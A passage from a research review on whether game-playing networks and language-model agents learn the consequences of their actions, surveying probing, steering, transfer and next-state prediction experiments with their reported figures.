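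The network used largely the same board representation for both games. Editing that representation in one game with directions from the other game's probe worked almost as well as using that game's own probe.

Many sequences of moves are legal in both games but lead to different boards. The researchers traced the choice between the two sets of rules to a small circuit in the fourth and fifth layers and steered it while keeping the moves the same. Of the probability the network gave to moves legal in only one of the games, the share on standard Othello's moves was 0.48 before steering, 0.68 after steering towards standard Othello and 0.01 after steering towards the variant. Steering is closer to the question of consequences than editing a square, because it changes which rules the network applies to work out how a move changes the board.

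Disabling the circuit reduced the total probability on legal moves only from 0.999 to 0.964. But the probability on moves that are legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115. An ordinary legality test would reveal little of this change, because the same moves are usually legal in both games.

A second variant deletes trapped disks, starts from a different board, and has a looser test for legal moves. Chawla and colleagues expected that, of 20 million random games of this variant, only about 19,500 would still be legal in standard Othello after five moves, 19 after ten, and at most one beyond twelve. When they gave the network longer sequences that were legal in both games, a probe identified 99% of squares correctly for the standard board but only 67% for the variant's.

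Half the training games came from the variant, so environment coverage was ample. The network still failed to keep track of the variant's board when the moves looked like standard Othello. This hardly affected its training score, because such sequences almost always come from standard Othello. The network did retain some of the variant's rules, since steering an early layer towards the variant raised the probe's accuracy from 67% to 77%.

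### Plans in Sokoban

Othello networks of this kind only have to output a legal move. In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that learned the game by trial and error over 250 million steps, without an explicit world model. Its levels came from a large computer-generated collection. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019), which introduced this type of agent, used 900,000 levels from the same collection for training.

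Bush's team trained probes on the agent's activations to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, if ever. Probes given only the current screen did much worse. Together, the predictions for all squares usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before it began, as one would expect if the agent was working them out during that time.

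To test whether the agent follows these plans, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. In 25 levels the agent had to choose a route for itself, and in another 25 it had to choose one for a box. The researchers rotated and mirrored these to get 200 levels of each type. Normally the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and its direction for moving onto the long route to the activations of the square where that route starts. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they repeated the procedure with directions from untrained probes.

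| Success rate | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, untrained probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, untrained probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The untrained probes succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely, so the 56.2% result in the first layer is only moderate evidence. The other results are hard to explain unless the encoded routes steer the agent.

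A box's route is a prediction of where the box will go, so this agent encodes future states as well as its own future moves. But the probes read only the future the agent is heading for, not what it predicts for a push it rejects, such as one that would trap a box in a corner. Bush and colleagues give examples in which the agent seems to draft a direct route, find it blocked and replace it with a longer one. These examples suggest that it evaluates alternatives, though the researchers did not measure how often this happens. The agent presumably trapped many boxes during training, so it at least had the chance to learn what such pushes do.

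The planning has limits. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes a similar network that solved zigzag levels of up to 15 by 15 squares, larger than its training levels. In larger levels, it pushed boxes through some lanes but could not find the rest of the route.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. Leela normally combines a neural network with a search that tries possible continuations. The researchers studied the network without the search. It receives the board and gives each move a probability.

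The network had learned to match the results of searches guided by an earlier version of itself. Its target for each training position therefore summarized how promising the available moves looked after the search had explored their consequences. Such targets cover the available actions much better than a record of moves played, and they reward a network for anticipating what a search would find.

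The researchers kept about 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not. In many of them, the player sacrifices a piece, the opponent captures it, and the player wins with the third move in the sequence. To test whether the network already encodes that third move when it chooses the first, the researchers used a probe, which predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

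The researchers made a small change to the board, such as adding a piece, that strongly affected the network's choice of move. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered board into the network's computation for the original board. When they did this at the third move's destination in one of the later layers, the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, had an average effect of only 0.55.

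In a further test, the team blocked the connections through which the network seems to compute what a piece could do after the third move. This reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested.

These interventions establish that the network depends on information about the future move. They are less specific than the Othello and Sokoban edits because they disrupt a prediction instead of replacing it with a chosen alternative and checking for the matching action. Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles likely to require look-ahead, so their results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games. They also followed only one line of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found that the same network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines, but that its look-ahead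 varies greatly with the position.

### When habit overrides look-ahead

A network can also compute the right move and then play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the winning move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output.

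Look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. Probes could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved, and disrupting this information still lowered the probability of the winning move. The network also estimates who will win from a given position, and in 97% of the puzzles this estimate was more favorable after the winning move than after the move the network chose.

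The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the puzzles, and in 68% the network preferred a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play, a preference the later layers showed more strongly. They tested this by steering a late layer to put less weight on the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, it solved 519 it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved.

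The training objective did not cause these failures. When the researchers ran the training search on the puzzles the network had failed, an average of 93% of the search effort went to the winning move. The network would have learned to play that move if these positions had appeared in training, but they most likely never did. So gaps in coverage can matter even when an agent predicts a consequence correctly, because it may still act out of habit. Similarly, an agent might delete a shared folder out of habit even when it foresees the loss. The evidence for this mechanism is strong in the chess network, but the steering experiments covered only that network.

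### The missing experiment

None of this establishes that varied training data made the networks plan. The closest evidence on whether variety helps a network encode the current state comes from the two original Othello networks. Li's probes misclassified 1.7% of squares in the network trained on random games and 9.4% in the one trained on championship games, but the random set was also far larger.

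Guez and colleagues came closest to testing how coverage affects planning. They trained Sokoban agents on 1,000, 10,000 or 900,000 levels. All the levels follow the same rules, so this varied state coverage but left environment coverage much the same. With 10,000 training levels, the larger of two networks had a success rate 6.5 percentage points lower on unseen levels than on training levels, while the smaller network's was 33.5 points lower. When given seven boxes instead of four, the larger network lost 3.5% of its performance and the smaller one lost 18.5%. Network design therefore made a big difference even when the training levels were the same. However, the researchers defined planning by behaviour and did not look for plans inside the agents.

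Bush and colleagues looked inside the agent's network at regular intervals during the first 50 million training steps. The agent began to benefit from extra thinking time around when its plans became readable. Since the set of levels stayed the same, this links planning to the amount of training but not to the variety of levels. They leave the role of training factors, such as architecture and environment dynamics, to future work.

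No study discussed here both varies the number of levels and checks for plans inside the agents. Researchers could train the same agent on each of Guez's three sets and repeat Bush's interventions. They would have to compare agents of similar skill, because otherwise an absence of plans might only mean that the agent had not learned to play. Agents trained on 1,000 levels solved a smaller share even of their own training levels. Guez and colleagues suspect that a larger set helps an agent progress from easier levels to harder ones.

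## Comparisons of agents trained on narrow and broad experience

Developers of language-model agents can rarely vary training data as cleanly as Guez's team varied Sokoban levels. They mostly train an agent in a few environments and test it in others. If broad experience teaches agents what their actions do, agents with broader experience should do better in unfamiliar environments.

### One environment at a time

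In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two small Qwen2.5 language models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, in five text environments. In WebShop the agent buys a product that fits a description, and in SearchQA it answers questions with a search engine. In TextCraft it crafts items from Minecraft, in ALFWorld it does household chores, and in BabyAI it finds objects in a grid of rooms. They trained each agent in one environment and then tested it in all five. The table shows each agent's change in score, in points, from before this training.

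| Trained on | 3B, same environment | 3B, other four | 7B, same environment | 7B, other four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebShop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the 3B model gained 50.7 points at home and 3.3 elsewhere, and the 7B model 41.5 and 3.4.

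Agents had much less trouble with new tasks in a familiar environment. Training the 7B model only on the easier WebShop tasks raised its score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5. The two sets of tasks share a transition function, but they also share commands, page layout and type of product description, so the contrast doesn't show which of these the agent had learned.

The best case of transfer is just as ambiguous. Training on SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. In an example from Xi and colleagues, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping instruction into the search box, while the trained one searched for the key details. The trained model may have learned to predict what a query will return, or just picked up a habit of writing better queries.

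Training in one environment can also make an agent worse in another. After training on BabyAI, the 7B model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent's reliance on the list of available actions that BabyAI gives at every step. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4.

### Adding more environments

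Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B model in one environment and then in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs. The second round usually did little harm to performance in the first environment. When an agent trained on WebShop was then trained on TextCraft, its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3, and it scored 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly better than an agent trained on TextCraft alone. Training on BabyAI also did no harm to WebShop performance if the agent had already trained on WebShop.

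Each pair leaves three environments that the agent has never seen, which makes 60 tests. The published scores average 3.8 points above those of the untrained model, compared with 3.4 points after training in a single environment. A third of the 60 scores are below the untrained model's. Training in a second environment therefore taught the agent a second skill but hardly prepared it for a third environment. The order of training sometimes mattered more than the number of environments. Training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score 15.6 points higher than the reverse order. Xi and colleagues do not report how much scores varied across repeated training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

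The team also trained an agent on a random mixture of all five environments and got about the same results as training on the five in sequence. The mixture improved the balance of scores, but they tested this agent only in environments it had trained in, so its results are not evidence of transfer.

Larger collections of training environments look more promising. *Agent-World* (2026) increased the number of environments in steps from zero to 1,978, and the average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. Scores rose more slowly after about 500 environments. Adding environments usually also adds training examples, so a result like this can't separate the effect of broader training data from the effect of more data.

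*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) comes closer to separating the effects of breadth and amount. A Llama model trained on 20,000 synthetic problems, covering four kinds of coding exercise, did better on mathematics tests than one trained on 25,000 real problems from coding contests. Breadth seems to have mattered more than amount, although the broader set was also synthetic rather than real.

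### When only the wording changes

An agent may do badly in a new environment because it can't predict what actions do there, or because it doesn't know how to phrase the commands. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens." for every invalid command, so an agent that knows what a microwave does but phrases the command wrongly gets the same message as an agent that doesn't know what a microwave does.

In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) renamed the actions in 16 environments but kept the tasks, the actions' effects and the descriptions of what each action does. In one version the new names were synonyms, and in the other they were meaningless symbols. AgentLM-14B, a model fine-tuned on recordings of a stronger model's behaviour, scored 61.2 on WebShop with the original names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols. The 70-billion-parameter version fell from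 50.2 to 2.3 with synonyms and 0 with symbols. Some agents kept trying to use the old names.

Most models without such fine-tuning performed well, which suggests that renaming did not make the tasks much harder. Some did not, such as GPT-5-mini, whose WebShop score dropped from 36.2 to 1.3 when the names were symbols.

Fine-tuning sometimes lowered an agent's score once the names changed. In ALFWorld, it raised Qwen3-8B's score from 46 to 51 under the original names. Under the two sets of new names, the fine-tuned model scored 36.5 and 37.5, while the original model scored 47 and 52. These results don't show that the fine-tuned agents had failed to learn what the actions do, because an agent that keeps using an old name might predict the action's effect perfectly and still see its benchmark score fall sharply.

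### Invented environments

In *AgentRefine*, Fu, He and colleagues (2025) made smaller changes to ALFWorld, such as rewording "clean … with" as "clean … using" and "go to" as "move to". The table shows success rates for four models based on Llama 3 8B. It omits a retraining experiment that involved no rewording but is included in the published averages.

| Model | Trained on ALFWorld | Original wording | Average of four rewordings | Lowest and highest |
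| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentGym | yes | 61.9% | 37.5% | 29.1%, 49.2% |
| Agent-FLAN | yes | 67.2% | 38.2% | 21.6%, 52.2% |
| AgentRefine | no | 44.8% | 50.4% | 45.5%, 54.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | no | 22.4% | 20.9% | 17.9%, 24.6% |

AgentGym and Agent-FLAN learned from recordings made in a fixed set of environments, including ALFWorld. They outperformed AgentRefine when the wording stayed the same but did worse on average when it changed.

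In the retraining experiment, Fu and colleagues removed the ALFWorld examples from Agent-FLAN's training data. These were only 672 of 34,440 examples, but without them the success rate on ALFWorld's household tasks fell from 67.2% to 1.5%. The remaining examples covered other agent tasks and apparently taught the model almost nothing it could use in the household ones.

AgentRefine's training data are much more varied. GPT-4o used short descriptions of fictional people to generate environments, each with places, objects, a task and a list of actions. It then played both the player and the game master, who decides what each action does. The player had to make at least two mistakes and correct them. During training, the model's input included the mistakes and their results, but the model was trained to imitate only the correct turns. The data therefore have broad environment coverage and somewhat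 better action coverage than ordinary expert data.

Fu and colleagues tested which parts of the training data mattered, using a smaller set of 8,000 examples. Leaving out the mistakes and corrections did not change the average success rate across the original and reworded versions of ALFWorld, which stayed close to 49%, but it lowered success in other unfamiliar environments. In a set of planning puzzles, success fell from 21.7% to 11.7%. Seeing the results of bad actions may therefore help an agent adapt to a new environment, even if it doesn't make the agent more robust to rewording.

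Halving the number of examples reduced the ALFWorld average to 31%. Fu and colleagues conclude that the amount of data matters most for robustness. However, GPT-4o generated a separate environment for each example, so halving the examples also halved the number of environments. GPT-4o also determined the effects of actions in these environments, so an agent trained on them can at best learn GPT-4o's predictions about consequences, including the mistaken ones.

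### Varied interfaces, same environment

If rewording is the main obstacle, varying the interface during training should help even when the environment stays the same. Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* by varying the software that connects a model to its tasks. They defined three versions of each of five components, such as the instructions, the tool format and the record of past steps, for a total of 243 combinations. One agent trained with a single combination and another with 18, on the same tasks and for the same number of training steps. On 18 combinations that neither had seen, the 4-billion-parameter agent with more varied training scored an average of 9.8 points higher across three benchmarks. With a different training algorithm, the advantage was 3.6 points.

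The underlying environments were the same in both conditions, so the agents had the same opportunities to learn how actions affect files and documents. Most of the improvement presumably came from handling the interface better. In a study that varied environments and interfaces together, researchers could easily mistake a gain of this size for better knowledge of consequences.

An agent trained on varied interfaces may still learn to rely on the names and layouts it has seen, since this earns the same reward as reading the tool descriptions. In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) therefore also changed the training objective. They showed the agent two versions of the same interface and penalised it for assigning different probabilities to equivalent tools. An ordinary agent's accuracy fell by nearly 25% on types of interface change withheld from training, and their method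 recovered 10.5%. The method also did better than training on the same varied interfaces without the penalty, so the objective again made a difference with coverage held constant.

### Repeated search orders

In *Align While Search*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an agent on expert searches for objects in simulated homes, then tested it in homes with a similar layout but with the objects in different places. In 84.5% of its searches, the agent visited the rooms in an order it had seen in training.

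Bae and colleagues interpret this as blind repetition. They add that more than half of the failures happened in such searches. But the large majority of all searches were of this kind, so that figure alone doesn't show that repetition caused the failures. A familiar order can also be sensible, since looking for a mug in the kitchen first works in most homes. Repetition doesn't require narrow fine-tuning either. GPT-4o-mini, which the team had not fine-tuned, produced distinct action sequences in only 21% of its runs, even though the layout and target changed each time.

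The result also doesn't show that the agent misunderstood its actions. An agent searching for a mug can correctly predict what opening a cupboard does and still be bad at deciding which cupboard to open next. In ALFWorld, a fine-tuned agent succeeded in 79.3% of tasks in familiar homes and 71.6% in unfamiliar ones. Bae and colleagues then added a procedure that estimates where the object probably is and updates the estimate after each observation. Without further training, success rose to 87.5% in familiar homes and 85.3% in unfamiliar ones. Much of the gap between them therefore came from the agent's poor use of its observations.

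### Shortcuts in robot data

Robot datasets allow a more precise analysis of when variety helps. The largest open collection, Open X-Embodiment, contains over a million episodes from many laboratories. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a simulation to test three robot policies trained on this collection. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three went to pick up a can of Coke. Both tasks are in the training data but come from different laboratories.

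Xing and colleagues divide what a robot observes into two groups of factors. The relevant factors u determine the right action y, for example the instruction and the position of the object. The irrelevant factors v, such as the camera's viewpoint, make no difference to it, so p(y | u, v) = p(y | u). A policy has learned a shortcut if its choice depends on v anyway. The training data encourage this when u and v are dependent, that is, when

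p(u, v) ≠ p(u) p(v).

To measure the dependence, the team uses the mutual information I(u, v), which is the number of bits that one factor reveals about the other, and divides it by the average entropy of the two:

Ī = 2 I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)).

Suppose two laboratories contribute equally many recordings and have no tasks or viewpoints in common, and that within each laboratory every task is equally likely from every viewpoint. The viewpoint then reveals which laboratory made the recording, and so does the task, so the two share exactly one bit. Xing and colleagues prove that in this case

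Ī = 4 / (C + 4),

where C is the sum of the entropies of u and v within each laboratory. If each laboratory has one task and one viewpoint, C = 0 and Ī = 1, so the viewpoint reveals the task completely. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, C = 8 and Ī = 1/3. This is the first cause they identify, low variety within each sub-dataset. However, the shared information is one bit in both cases. Variety only makes it a smaller part of the total.

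The second cause is the gap between sub-datasets. Ī can be nonzero even if both sub-datasets contain all the same tasks and viewpoints, although the team's formula implies otherwise. Suppose there are two tasks and two viewpoints, chosen independently within each sub-dataset. The first task and the first viewpoint each appear 90% of the time in one sub-dataset and 10% of the time in the other. Someone who guesses the task from the viewpoint will then be right 82% of the time. This dependence between task and viewpoint disappears if at least one of them also has the same distribution in both sub-datasets.

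### Why more sources can make it worse

More generally, if m laboratories each have their own tasks and viewpoints, the viewpoint and the task share log₂ m bits of information. With four tasks and four viewpoints per laboratory, Ī rises from 1/3 for two laboratories to 2/3 for sixteen. The larger collection is far more varied, but the viewpoint is also a better clue to the task.

Xing and colleagues counted 182,158 different task instructions in Open X-Embodiment, of which only 165 appear in more than one sub-dataset. Most sub-datasets have fewer than ten tasks.

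The researchers tested the idea in a simulation where a robot arm had to put a bowl on a plate. Each of two sub-datasets paired a range of viewpoints with a set of starting positions for the bowl, and the tests swapped the pairings. Three robot models initially failed every swapped test. Widening the range of viewpoints within each sub-dataset, or moving the two ranges closer together, raised success above zero for all three. Adding more bowl positions helped the two models that receive language instructions but not the third, which works from images alone.

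In another experiment, the researchers increased the number of camera viewpoints from two to ten but gave each of the ten tasks its own. One of the models, MiniVLA, then failed every swapped test. With two viewpoints, the viewpoint indicated only which half of the tasks a recording belonged to (one bit), whereas with ten it identified the exact task (about 3.3 bits).

The remedy is to vary the factors independently. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π₀, a robot model pretrained on large datasets, on demonstrations with a real arm. One camera was always paired with one object and its instruction, and a second camera with another object and instruction. When they swapped the cameras, the robot succeeded in 20% of trials and got an average shortcut score of 0.6, on a scale where 1 means it clearly ignored the instruction. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints,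 success rose to 75% and the shortcut score fell to zero. Generating artificial images of each scene from the other viewpoint also raised success, to 55%, and lowered the score to 0.15. Each condition had only ten trials.

The third object worked surprisingly well, given that the viewpoint still perfectly predicted which of the two original objects the robot should pick up. This was probably because the robot now needed the instruction to choose correctly. From either camera, the right object was sometimes the original one for that view and sometimes the new one.

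The folder agent would need recordings of shared folders whose names begin with "tmp". Recordings from 200 more companies, each with its own naming scheme, would not help if a folder's type could be predicted from its name at every company.

Stopping an agent from relying on a shortcut does not by itself give it a world model. A robot that ignores its instruction may grasp the wrong object skillfully and accurately predict what closing its gripper will do. If it follows the instruction once the shortcut is removed, that does not show whether it has learned anything new about the effects of its movements.

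### What success on new tasks can show

An agent that succeeds in an unfamiliar environment can't have memorised the solution or depend entirely on the names and layouts it trained on. But its knowledge may come from somewhere other than its agent training. Xi's 7B model scored 67 on BabyAI before any of that training. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of training environments, attributes the strong transfer in mathematics, code and science to how common these subjects are in pretraining data. This may also partly explain why coding exercises helped with mathematics.

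An agent may well know the consequences of its actions from pretraining. If so, its success is weak evidence about whether training in a wider range of environments would have taught it the same thing.

Most of these benchmarks also score only whether the agent completed the task. An agent needs only one reliable way to do that, and it can often find one without knowing what other actions would have done. A shopping benchmark covers a much narrower range of goals than the theorem of Richens and colleagues does.

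A more informative test would keep an action's name and change its effect, the reverse of what Gu and colleagues did. Researchers could move the folder agent to a service where "delete" removes a shared folder from one account only. The agent would need a description of the change or a chance to observe it, since even a perfect model of the old service would otherwise make wrong predictions. If it then started using "delete" on shared folders where that was now the better choice, that would be good evidence that it chooses commands for their effects. None of the agent comparisons above included such a test.

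## Experiments that train agents to predict the next state

The agents in these comparisons were trained only to act well, so anything they learned about the consequences of their actions was a by-product. Other teams have also trained agents to predict the next state, so that the agents have to learn what follows from an action as well as which action to take.

### The results of actions the expert did not take

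If a shop page has thirty buttons, an expert's recording shows the result of clicking only one of them, and more recordings mostly show the same click again. Behaviour cloning does not train the agent to predict even that result.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, fill this gap in four steps:

1. Take each state s_i in the expert's recordings and pick K actions a_i^j that the expert did not take there.
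2. Carry out each of these actions from that state and record the state s_i^j that follows.
3. Train the language model to predict that next state from the current state and the action.
4. Train the same model to imitate the expert's actions in the usual way.

The loss in the third step is

L = −Σ_i Σ_j log p_θ(s_i^j | s_i, a_i^j).

The model receives an action and predicts the state that follows. Because states are text, this is ordinary next-word prediction. The training data also includes the expert's transitions. Next-state prediction and policy training adjust the same parameters θ, so any world model that results is implicit in the policy.

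The expert's recordings help even an agent that explores for itself, because they take it to states it would rarely reach alone. Suppose a task has ten stages with ten commands each, and at every stage only one command leads on while the others end the attempt. A random walk reaches the last stage about once in a billion attempts. An agent that follows the expert can try the other nine commands at every stage in 90 trials. Branching thus combines the expert's coverage of deep states with nearly the action coverage of random-walk data. But each branch is only one action long, so it stays near the expert's path and misses any effect of that action that appears several steps later.

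The untrained agent generally proposes the alternative actions. In ALFWorld, the team instead drew eight at random from the commands available in each state. Together with the expert's own action, these turned 21,031 expert steps into 189,279 transitions.

The folder agent's technician could do the same by restoring a test account to each point in the expert's sessions. The method requires trying commands safely, so it can't be used on a live server.

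### What the agents gained

Zhang's team tested three small language models in eight environments. They also tried a method called reflection, in which the model sees the results of the expert's action and of the alternatives, then explains why the expert's action was better. They then trained the model to produce this explanation followed by the expert's action. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's success rates in percent, except for SearchQA, where it shows a score for overlap with the correct answer.

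| Environment | Task | Imitation only | With prediction | With reflection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | household chores | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld | simple laboratory experiments | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner | itineraries for several days | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 | multi-step use of software tools | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench | customer service for a shop | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
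| SearchQA | questions that need several searches | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop | buying a product that fits a description | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite | tasks on realistic websites | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Training agents to predict the next state improved results in all 24 combinations of model and environment, by 5.0 points on average, and reflection improved them by 6.5. On WebShop, agents with either kind of early experience did better with an eighth of the expert recordings than agents trained by imitation did with all of them. After equal amounts of reinforcement learning, agents that had first learned to predict were still 4 to 6 points ahead on ALFWorld and 7 to 11 points ahead on WebShop.

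In out-of-domain tests in three environments, prediction raised scores by an average of 4.8 points, compared with 3.5 points in the familiar versions of the same environments. But most of these tests changed things other than the effects of actions. In ALFWorld, for instance, the rooms were unfamiliar but the commands worked as before.

One BFCLv3 test did change what the agent could do, by withholding a tool it needed. Llama 3.1 8B handled the missing tool in 8.0% of tasks before any training, 1.3% after imitation and 4.0% with prediction. Each figure represents only a handful of tasks, but prediction seems to have recovered only part of the performance lost through imitation.

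The recorded results also vary in how much they reveal, so a dataset can include an action but leave out its most important consequence. In a sample of the ALFWorld data, two of the three alternative commands return "Nothing happens." An agent that learns to predict this avoids wasting steps, but it has learned when a command is useless, which is closer to a precondition than an effect. In a more worrying sample from BFCLv3, the agent has to move a log file. The sample includes a long list of other commands, among them "rm", which deletes files, and the target text for all of them is only that they cannot help with the task. A model trained on this example learns that deletion is unhelpful here, but not that it destroys the file. The reflection written for the same example does mention that "rm" would remove the file.

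### Exploring before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning already lets an agent see the results of its own actions, but the reward mostly pushes it towards whatever has worked so far. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Internalizing World Models via Self-Play Finetuning for Agentic RL*, measured this narrowing in small language models that played puzzles. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's success rate on a single attempt at a Sokoban level from 16.3% to 25.6%, but lowered its chance of solving a level at least once in eight attempts from 47.3% to 34.0%.

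Their method, SPA, adds a stage before reinforcement learning in which the agent learns how the game works. The untrained model plays and writes down the current state, its prediction of the next state and its move. The researchers replace its descriptions with the true states from the game and fine-tune the model on the corrected text. Because the models had trouble reading the game's grid of symbols, the researchers also add the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets.

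The table shows how often Qwen2.5-1.5B succeeded on a single attempt. In FrozenLake, the player has to cross an icy grid without falling into a hole.

| Game | Reinforcement learning | With coordinates | With coordinates and transition training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sokoban | 25.6% | 52.7% | 59.8% |
| FrozenLake | 22.1% | 27.6% | 70.9% |
| Sudoku | 0.0% | 39.1% | 59.6% |

The paper's main comparison is between the first and last columns. In Sokoban, most of the improvement between them came from the coordinates, and transition training added only 7.1 points. In FrozenLake, transition training added 43.3 points. This model's small gain in Sokoban is not typical, since the other three models gained between 16 and 24 points there from transition training.

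The agents' learning was specific to the game. An agent trained on Sokoban succeeded in FrozenLake 15.9% of the time, slightly below the untrained model's 17.2%. Transition training on a small FrozenLake grid did help on a larger grid with the same rules. An agent moved from Sokoban levels with one box to larger levels with two solved 0.9% of them. An agent trained directly on the harder levels solved 0.1%, so neither had really learned to play them.

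### How much data a predictor needs

Success at a task measures prediction only indirectly. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured it directly by fine-tuning separate language models to predict the environment's response from the history and an action. For four of their five environments, they recorded GPT-4o and kept both its failures and its successes. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the true response exactly.

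| Environment | Training recordings | Best prompted model | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy levels off at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | 40,000 | 77.0% | 99.9% | about 20,000 |
| ScienceWorld | 40,000 | 73.1% | 98.6% | about 20,000 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 40,000 | 49.1% | 70.6% | about 20,000 |
| WebShop | 70,000 | 66.1% | 79.1% | about 70,000 |
| StableToolBench (calls to online tools) | 160,000 | 0.0% | 48.9% | not within 160,000 |

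The prompted models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, received at most three examples and no further training. They could evidently predict a good deal of what happens in a simulated kitchen, but a much smaller model trained on enough recordings was far more accurate.

The figures for ALFWorld and ScienceWorld somewhat overstate how well the predictor performs, because the researchers gave it the simulator's starting configuration. That configuration can include things the agent can't see, such as the contents of a closed drawer.

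GPT-4o succeeded in 29.4% of WebShop tasks when it acted in the real shop. When it shopped inside the predictor and the researchers repeated its actions in the real shop, the success rate was only 16.5%. The gap almost disappeared once they gave the predictor the real search results at the start. The predictor had apparently learned what clicks do but not which products the shop sells. A dataset can therefore cover an environment's rules much better than its facts.

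Environment coverage helped too. With 1,000 recordings from each environment, a predictor trained on several environments was usually more accurate than one trained on a single environment, especially in TextWorld and WebShop. The single-environment predictor was more accurate only in StableToolBench. By contrast, training in two environments helped Xi's agents little in unfamiliar ones. An important difference is that Li's predictors had already seen recordings from every test environment.

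Li's team also tested whether it matters whose behaviour the predictor learns from. They trained one ScienceWorld predictor on 4,000 recordings of GPT-4o and another on 1,000 recordings from each of four models. They then let four other agents act inside each predictor, replayed those actions in the real environment, and divided each agent's success rate in the replay by its success rate when it acted in the real environment directly.

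| Agent absent from the training data | One model's behaviour | Four models' behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 1.06 | 1.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.91 |

These results support a weaker claim than Li and colleagues' conclusion that diverse behaviour is crucial. Most of the improvement in the average comes from GPT-4o-mini, the weakest agent, whose replayed success rate rose from 6.2% to 10.3%. The average replayed success rate of the four agents hardly changed, at 33.3% and 33.7%. A weak agent does things that strong agents don't, so it would plausibly benefit most from mixed data. But all four models in the mixture were fairly capable, so the experiment didn't widen action coverage much.

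An agent can consult a next-state predictor before taking an irreversible step, or it can be trained to predict next states itself. Li's team used the second approach, which is also used in the early experience method. They trained an agent to predict the next state before it learned to act, and it reached higher success rates after reinforcement learning in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld.

### When in training prediction has to start

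Early experience and SPA both add prediction after a model has finished its general training. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, argue that this can be too late. They fine-tuned a model with 2 billion parameters to write a forecast before each action, with a plan for the coming steps and an estimate of the chance of success. The model used the required format in 99.86% of its responses on search tasks, but its average score was 37.4, compared with 38.2 for the same model without forecasts. After reinforcement learning, the scores were 47.0 with forecasts and 46.1 without. Forecasts also made little difference for Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-7B.

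The team calls this the format-capability gap, meaning that the model had learned to write what looks like foresight but could not predict reliably. The evidence is the lack of improvement and examples of wrong or misleading forecasts.

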